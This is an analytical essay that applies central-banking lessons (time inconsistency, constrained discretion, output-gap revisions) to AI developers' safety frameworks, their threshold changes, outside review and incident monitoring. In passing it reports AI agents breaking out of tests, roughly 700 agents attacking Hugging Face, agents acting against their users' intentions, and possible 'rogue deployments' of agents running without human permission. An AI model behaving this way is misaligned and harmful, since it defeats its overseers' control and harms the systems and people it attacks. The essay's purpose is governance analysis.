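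Central banks usually compromise through what Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called "constrained discretion" in 1997. The bank commits to a public goal and uses its judgement about how to reach it. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor must write an open letter explaining why and how long it will take to return. The governor first had to do this in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 per cent. The letter carries no penalty, but the Bank cannot avoid writing it by choosing an easier target, because the government sets the target.

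### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy published by December 2026. It keeps the old ones online and has issued marked-up copies for five of the eight revisions. The table sorts the main changes and adds one correction to a published risk rating.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Kind of change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Made self-copying a checkpoint that leads to more tests, not stronger safeguards | Required response | Looser |
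| October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests and the sixfold compute margin with a case argued from all the evidence | Threshold (trigger) | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Threshold | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Required response | Looser |
| February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause, and made stronger security a recommendation to the industry | Required response | Looser |
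| February 2026 | Removed nuclear and radiological weapons, references to cyber operations and the lower automated-research threshold | Threshold | Looser |
| April and July 2026 | Reworded the automated-research threshold | Threshold | Mostly narrower |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | Threshold | Narrower |
| August 2026 | Raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" | Estimate | Higher risk |

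Most of the changes to the rules loosened or narrowed them, while the one revised estimate went up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the cause of that increase. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which Anthropic's February report had overlooked. Staff read 92 of the transcripts that an AI model had flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse.

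The August report also raised the rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The new rating applied to the current models and reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so it did not correct February's judgement.

Two of the amendments that loosened the rules came just before the old text might have mattered. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It said the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from the few employees who could steal a model. In February 2026 it removed the lower automated-research threshold, two weeks after saying that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out.

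Time inconsistency predicts this timing. But companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it, so the timing alone cannot show whether Anthropic was giving in to temptation or correcting a mistake.

Removing cyber operations from Anthropic's policy was a smaller change than it sounds, because the policy had never set a formal threshold for them and listed them only as a capability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found no explanation for the removal. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Leaving cyber out was harder to justify after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real systems.

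### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet the new threshold, a model must let a well-funded team design and use such a weapon when the team would otherwise have needed one of a few hundred leading specialists.

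In August Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The same models might therefore have crossed the old one.

There is a good case for the new wording because it describes the team and names a baseline, the best AI models of 2023, which makes two evaluators more likely to reach the same answer. Anthropic said the change made the threshold track the threat more closely. But a model that made ten competent scientists much faster, without replacing any specialist, could be just as dangerous and would not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as the main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

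The change probably made little immediate difference to safeguards, because Anthropic's plan for this threshold is mostly to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. Anthropic also reported enough for readers to apply both the old and new wordings. The danger is greater when a company publishes only the result under the new wording.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. From the start in 2023, the commitment had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to less by default, and promises more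 only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the threat of a pause gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

Strict rules do have the weakness raised in that second argument. Staff who cannot change the rule are tempted to change the estimate instead. The euro area has had this problem with its fiscal rules, which tied permitted budget deficits to the output gap. A larger estimate of slack allowed a government to borrow more, and several governments pressed the European Commission to change how it estimated the gap.

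Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some internal models as well as public ones.

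Their defence has limits. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies may weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

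Mowshowitz's objection concerns thresholds in general. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to rewrite the threshold or ignore the crossing. He would sometimes honour the rule even when it looks mistaken, because a company rushing towards a release will find reasons for an exception. He accepts that companies must be able to loosen rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but he wants a much stronger justification for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

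An event in November supports that last expectation. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company held back a new model and limited staff use of it because its safeguards were not good enough. No binding rule appears to have required this. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but product teams could not have counted on this delay a year earlier, so it gave them less reason to prepare than a believable rule would have.

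### The other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework made both kinds of rule change. It removed persuasion from the list of tracked capabilities, and it allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. With Astra, OpenAI departed from the framework before amending it. The framework called for a halt to development, but OpenAI paused only some of its work.

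In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two companies were looking at much the same technology, which suggests that the evidence did not settle whether such a threshold was needed.

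These clauses could reinforce one another. If three companies may each loosen their safeguards when a rival does, a breach by one can allow the other two to loosen theirs. OpenAI's conditions offer partial protection, because a company that must announce an adjustment gives others the chance to dispute it.

### Who sets, measures and decides

Economists' main answer to time inconsistency was to give the decision to someone who feels the temptation less. In the 1980s and 1990s, many governments gave independent central banks control of interest rates, partly because ministers facing an election might want a short boom. In Britain, one institution sets the goal, another sets interest rates, and a third measures the result.

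| Task | British monetary policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal or threshold | Government | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves |
| Measure the result | Office for National Statistics | Anthropic, with some outside testing |
| Decide what to do | Bank of England committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Explain | Open letter, minutes and forecasts | Risk reports, with redactions |

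The comparison makes central banks look slightly better than they are, because their own staff estimate the output gap. But a central bank has no shares to sell or product to launch. Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which since April 2026 has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not demanded one for the August report.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants part of the decision to be governed by law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. That would address the temptation more directly than any company policy, provided the centre had enough expertise to judge the estimates itself.

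Outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to show them. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and must now disclose that each redaction exists. In July it also reduced internal access to the full report, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic asked a Claude model to review part of the August report, and the model objected that the company had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic published the objection and called it fair.

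The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have changed several times. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, in the spring METR saw five passages missing from the public February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) record in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing, but they worked only from the company's internal report.

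On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access as its own risk team and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Yet Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the resulting assessment of research speed. Reviewers with deep access could therefore publish their conclusions but not most of the support for them, a limit that did not apply to reviewers with little access.

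Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR is small, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank supervisor's access is guaranteed by law. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the July models is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what the company says, but METR can do no more than disagree.

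Auditors could add another check. Anthropic promises that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and Amodei wants auditing to be part of the law. But an auditor needs an agreed standard, and a company that hires its auditor can also replace it. An audit of procedure also would not by itself show whether the capability estimate was right.

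### What an archive would hold

The studies of the output gap were possible because the Federal Reserve had kept its staff's old forecasts and later released them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia also maintains a public archive of US economic data as they stood at each date since 1965. Researchers can therefore check, even decades later, what the Fed's policy committee knew when it made a decision.

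Parts of such an archive exist for AI. Anthropic's old policies preserve the wording of its thresholds, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former safety goals with their original text, target dates and outcomes. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its own filters. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, and recorded success on 6 October. METR (2026) published its original review of the February report and the updated version, with a list of the differences.

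The missing piece is a dated record of the capability estimates themselves, connected to the decisions. Besides the test conditions and error range, each entry would need:

- the exact threshold and trigger in force on that date
- the response that the policy required, and what the company did
- every later estimate for the same model under the same wording
- after any rewording, estimates under both the old and new text for at least a year

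The overlap, when estimates are made under both the old and new wording, matters most. Suppose a company reports a 30 per cent chance in February that a model has crossed a threshold, then rewords the threshold and reports a 15 per cent chance in August. The archive shows that the August figure would have been 60 per cent under February's wording. New evidence had doubled the estimate, but the new wording cut it by three-quarters, so the risk seemed to have halved.

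Outsiders could also check whether estimates usually err in one direction, whether later estimates fall inside the stated ranges as often as they should, and whether companies tend to loosen rules just before a crossing. For example, if 3 months out of 36 come just before an expected crossing, a randomly timed amendment has a 1 in 12 chance of falling in one of them. If there were six amendments, three or more would fall in those months by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Such a result would not prove bad faith, but it would justify asking for the evidence behind each change.

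Some entries would contain dangerous biological information or commercial secrets. A company could deposit these entries with an outside body for later release, as it could with its forecasts, so that nobody could rewrite them before then.

Publication can also change what people are willing to write. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's policy committee agreed to release transcripts of its meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that afterward less experienced members came better prepared but debated less and kept closer to the chairman's themes. A safety panel that expects publication might likewise argue less openly, so an archive should record each member's estimate before the panel meets.

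## Which lessons carry over from central banking

An archive of capability estimates is worth keeping only if developers can learn from it as central banks learnt from theirs. That depends on six premises, each roughly true of a central bank:

1. Outcomes show the policymaker when an estimate was wrong.
2. The policymaker can undo a mistake.
3. One authority makes the decision.
4. The policy instrument comes in degrees.
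5. The latent quantity moves slowly.
6. There are plenty of past estimates to study.

AI developers are in a different position on all six, but the differences vary in size and affect different lessons.

### Incidents as a substitute for inflation

A central bank that misjudges the output gap gets a new inflation figure every month, so it can eventually see the mistake. AI developers have no such series for catastrophes. If catastrophes happened at random, at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years, so the absence of catastrophes since the first frameworks of 2023 rules out very little.

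Smaller incidents are more common but hard to interpret. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the number of reports depends on how likely each use is to cause harm, how much people use the technology and what share of incidents they report. If reports rise from 10 to 40 while use triples and the share reported doubles, each use has become a third less likely to cause harm.

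California avoids much of this problem for self-driving cars because companies testing them must report collisions and the state records the miles driven. In a database built from media reports, Abraham and colleagues found only 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed failures of containment and monitoring that no benchmark score had shown. But OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Early accounts described one or two agents, but METR later found that roughly 700 had attacked over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). First accounts of an incident can therefore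 need as much revision as first estimates of the output gap.

Outsiders also see only some of the incidents. By May, METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

Banking and aviation offer precedents for learning from near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the Basel II rules, under which banks use near misses to manage operational risk, and international aviation rules that require no-blame investigations. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, because somebody has to work out the causes. METR wants investigators to find out which training encouraged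 the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Experts quoted by Common Dreams say no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise for such investigations, and that outsiders examined the Hugging Face incident only with OpenAI's consent.

Incidents can partly substitute for inflation figures when the danger is AI agents escaping control. They are a poor substitute when the danger is biological weapons, because a break-in by agents is almost no evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. Scarce feedback weakens the lessons that rely on outcomes to expose errors, including difference rules and learning from revisions. It strengthens the case for acting at a low probability of danger, because a catastrophe could be the first clear evidence of a mistake.

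### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A committee that raises interest rates too far can cut them at its next meeting, although some of the damage will remain. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise add a filter or withdraw access. But once the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) have been published or stolen, others can copy them and the developer cannot recall them.

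Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what economists call quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth 10 if the model is harmless and −30 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of danger. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. If a test could show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay reduced the value by 1, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7 on average, so the company should wait even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

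This argument works best when people can learn without taking the step, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls "independent learning". *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes such learning and finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely and the sectors that have not yet adopted the technology are not locked into it.

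In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. Adopting it everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, it gains 0.7 on average in the second, so full adoption is best. If it cannot, any level of adoption loses on average, so society should not adopt the technology.

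Developers learn in both ways. They can discover much of what an AI model can do before release, but some failures appear only when many people use it. Together, the two models support testing first, then offering hosted access to a growing number of users, and publishing weights last, if at all.

Irreversibility is thus a reason to add safeguards before danger is proven and to delay release. However, as the OECD notes in its account of quasi-option value, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A developer can remove an unnecessary filter within days but may never regain a lead lost during an unnecessary halt.

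### Several developers, one shared risk

The Federal Reserve has no rival that can set a lower dollar interest rate, but an AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful company, and the danger may remain. How much one company's restraint helps depends on the danger. If three companies offer equally capable models and two install filters, an attacker can use the third. If the danger comes from a company's own agents, its restraint at least removes its share of the risk.

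Even then, the incentive to hold back may be too weak. Suppose each of three developers adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. A developer that stops alone reduces its expected loss by 2, so it will carry on if it would lose 3 by falling behind. If all three stopped, each would reduce its expected loss by 6 and none would fall behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the usual advice to delay risky investments fails here, because a company that drops out of the race is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the winner. Even the risk of a very large catastrophe may therefore not deter it from racing.

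*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model in which three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on how much computing power the labs devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, so the results illustrate the incentives and are not a forecast. They also depend on safety research making steady progress while the labs slow down.

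The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent even if every lab used a quarter of its computing power for safety. The labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. But publication is irreversible, so a remedy for the third problem could make the second worse.

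Competition may not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each choose how fast to develop. When the hazard is intermediate, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. A believable joint commitment could then move them from racing to holding back. Anthropic gave the danger of pausing alone as a reason for weakening its own commitments, but it says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

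The trigger formula still works for a single company, but it can give the wrong answer for society. It counts only the harm that the company's safeguards would prevent, which is small if attackers can switch to another model. Competition therefore weakens the case for burdensome restraint by one company and strengthens the case for common rules. Central banks' experience offers little guidance on how to agree on them.

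### Safeguards that come in degrees

Many AI safeguards are adjustable, even where the threshold that triggers them is not.

| Measure | What the developer can vary | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How much activity to check, and how closely | Yes |
| Filters | How readily they block a request | Yes |
| Access | Selected partners, vetted users or everyone | Yes, but users keep what they have learnt |
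| Training | Which runs to pause, and for how long | Yes, but not the lost time |
| Publication of weights | Little beyond the date and the choice of model | No |

Developers already use this flexibility. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, but that neither was stopping. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's partial pause as its first in response to safety concerns. Monitoring burdens developers less than a pause but still requires extra computing, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20 per cent during development.

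A framework could adjust safeguards gradually, as regulators do with the buffer they require of banks. Suppose a company closely reviews 10 per cent of a model's activity when the probability of danger is 5 per cent, and raises that share linearly to 100 per cent when the probability is 50 per cent. A 5-point error in the probability would then change the share by 10 points, instead of switching the safeguard on or off.

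Some protections are useful only above a minimum strength. When Anthropic explained in February 2026 why it had rewritten its policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Weaker security still stops less capable thieves, but a company has to start working towards the higher standard before its tests reach a trigger.

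Of the lessons from central banking, adjusting policy gradually as the evidence changes carries over best. It applies to monitoring, filters and access. Brainard's reason for caution, that a policy with uncertain effects may overshoot its target, mostly does not apply, because adding a filter cannot overshoot. A developer still needs a firm threshold for publishing a model's weights.

### A faster-moving target

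Between 2012 and 2020 the Federal Reserve's median estimate of u* fell by less than 0.2 points a year. At that pace, u* takes nearly four years to move by one standard error, if the standard error is about 0.65 points, as Staiger and colleagues' interval for 1990 implies. For a capability index with a standard error of 2 points, the frontier moves by one standard error in about six weeks at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, and in 17 days at the rate from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

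A central bank's main problem is the error in its estimate, while an AI developer must worry just as much about the estimate's age. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that AI agents inside four leading developers could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. METR expected agents to get better at making them hard to stop within months.

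When AI progresses quickly, slow studies are less useful for ruling out danger, and there is more reason to test often and have safeguards in place before the results arrive. Fast progress may also justify slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a disaster would be very harmful and the damage grows with the technology's power, faster growth eventually makes slower adoption best. This is because the potential damage also grows faster, while the benefits lost in a short delay are small compared with those that come later. They warn that the result depends on their assumptions.

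Progress also affects when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early for safety research with pausing later. If safety research is equally productive at every stage and its findings remain useful, pausing early is best. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would go out of date. Both conditions could hold for AI, but a later pause leaves models built in the meantime with less protection.

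### Three years of frameworks

Orphanides and van Norden studied 32 years of quarterly estimates, or 128 quarters. METR's series of time horizons had two clear episodes of revision in its first two years. The difference in the amount of evidence is smaller than it looks, because errors in the quarterly estimates persisted from one quarter to the next. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.9, 128 quarters contain about as much information about the average error as seven independent observations.

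The record of output gap revisions also includes other countries and covers booms, recessions and changes in productivity growth. AI frameworks date only from September 2023, and most of the models they cover are already obsolete. No developer can yet use past revisions to estimate how large its errors typically are, let alone whether its estimates are usually too high or too low. Developers cannot use the output gap's error rates either, because nothing links errors in output gap estimates to errors in capability estimates.

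But AI testers can retest old models, whereas economists cannot rerun 1975 with a different interest rate. A developer that regularly retested its old models could build up a useful record much faster than central banks did.

The lesson about robust rules applies more strongly to AI than to central banking, because it matters most when nobody knows how large the errors are. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) examines which rules give a regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever process a company uses to learn about a technology's risks. Such a rule can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. A regulator who knew how the company learns could choose a better rule, but this one works without that knowledge.

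### Who should have to prove what

The most serious objection to the analogy is that an economy always has an interest rate, whereas nobody has to train or release a more powerful model. A committee can do harm by setting the rate too high or too low, so it has to balance the two errors. Treating the decision to train or release a model the same way can make a dangerous experiment look like routine management.

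*Taking control* (2023) argues that frameworks built on tests for dangerous capabilities "reverse the burden of proof", because development continues until somebody finds a danger. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect a power plant to add no more than 0.1 per cent to the cancer risk of people living nearby, and the operator has to show that it meets the standard. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes that AI developers likewise show that risks stay below limits set by regulators. The evidence would include how a model behaves, what researchers can learn about its internal workings and how the company trained it. This evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

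Part of the disagreement disappears when both sides state a probability. Requiring safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 5 per cent means a developer can go without them only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the model is below the danger level. Under a low trigger, the developer therefore needs evidence of safety to go without safeguards. A framework that requires safeguards only after strong evidence of danger has a high trigger, and nothing in central banking supports a high trigger when the risk is a catastrophe.

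The default still matters when the panel can learn little from tests, as with the quick biology tests that most new models pass. A model without good evidence either way stays unreleased if the developer must show that it is safe, but the developer can release it if somebody else must show that it is dangerous. Requiring evidence of safety also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, since uncertainty would block the release.

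However, the requirement does not remove the measurement problem. Reviewers of a safety case must still judge an unobservable capability from saturated tests and short records, and a company that wants to release its model will choose the most favourable evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The standard may also be impossible to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes an early Anthropic policy that said affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". If that is still true of a model, the requirement amounts to a halt, and a company that halts alone risks falling behind its competitors.

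The objection is strongest for irreversible steps, where a regulator should require evidence of safety from every developer, and weaker for steps that a developer can take gradually and undo. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring safety cases could encourage companies to release models in phases. A company that could not show that publishing a model's weights was safe might still be able to justify hosted access for a few hundred vetted users, then use what it learned from them to argue for the next step.
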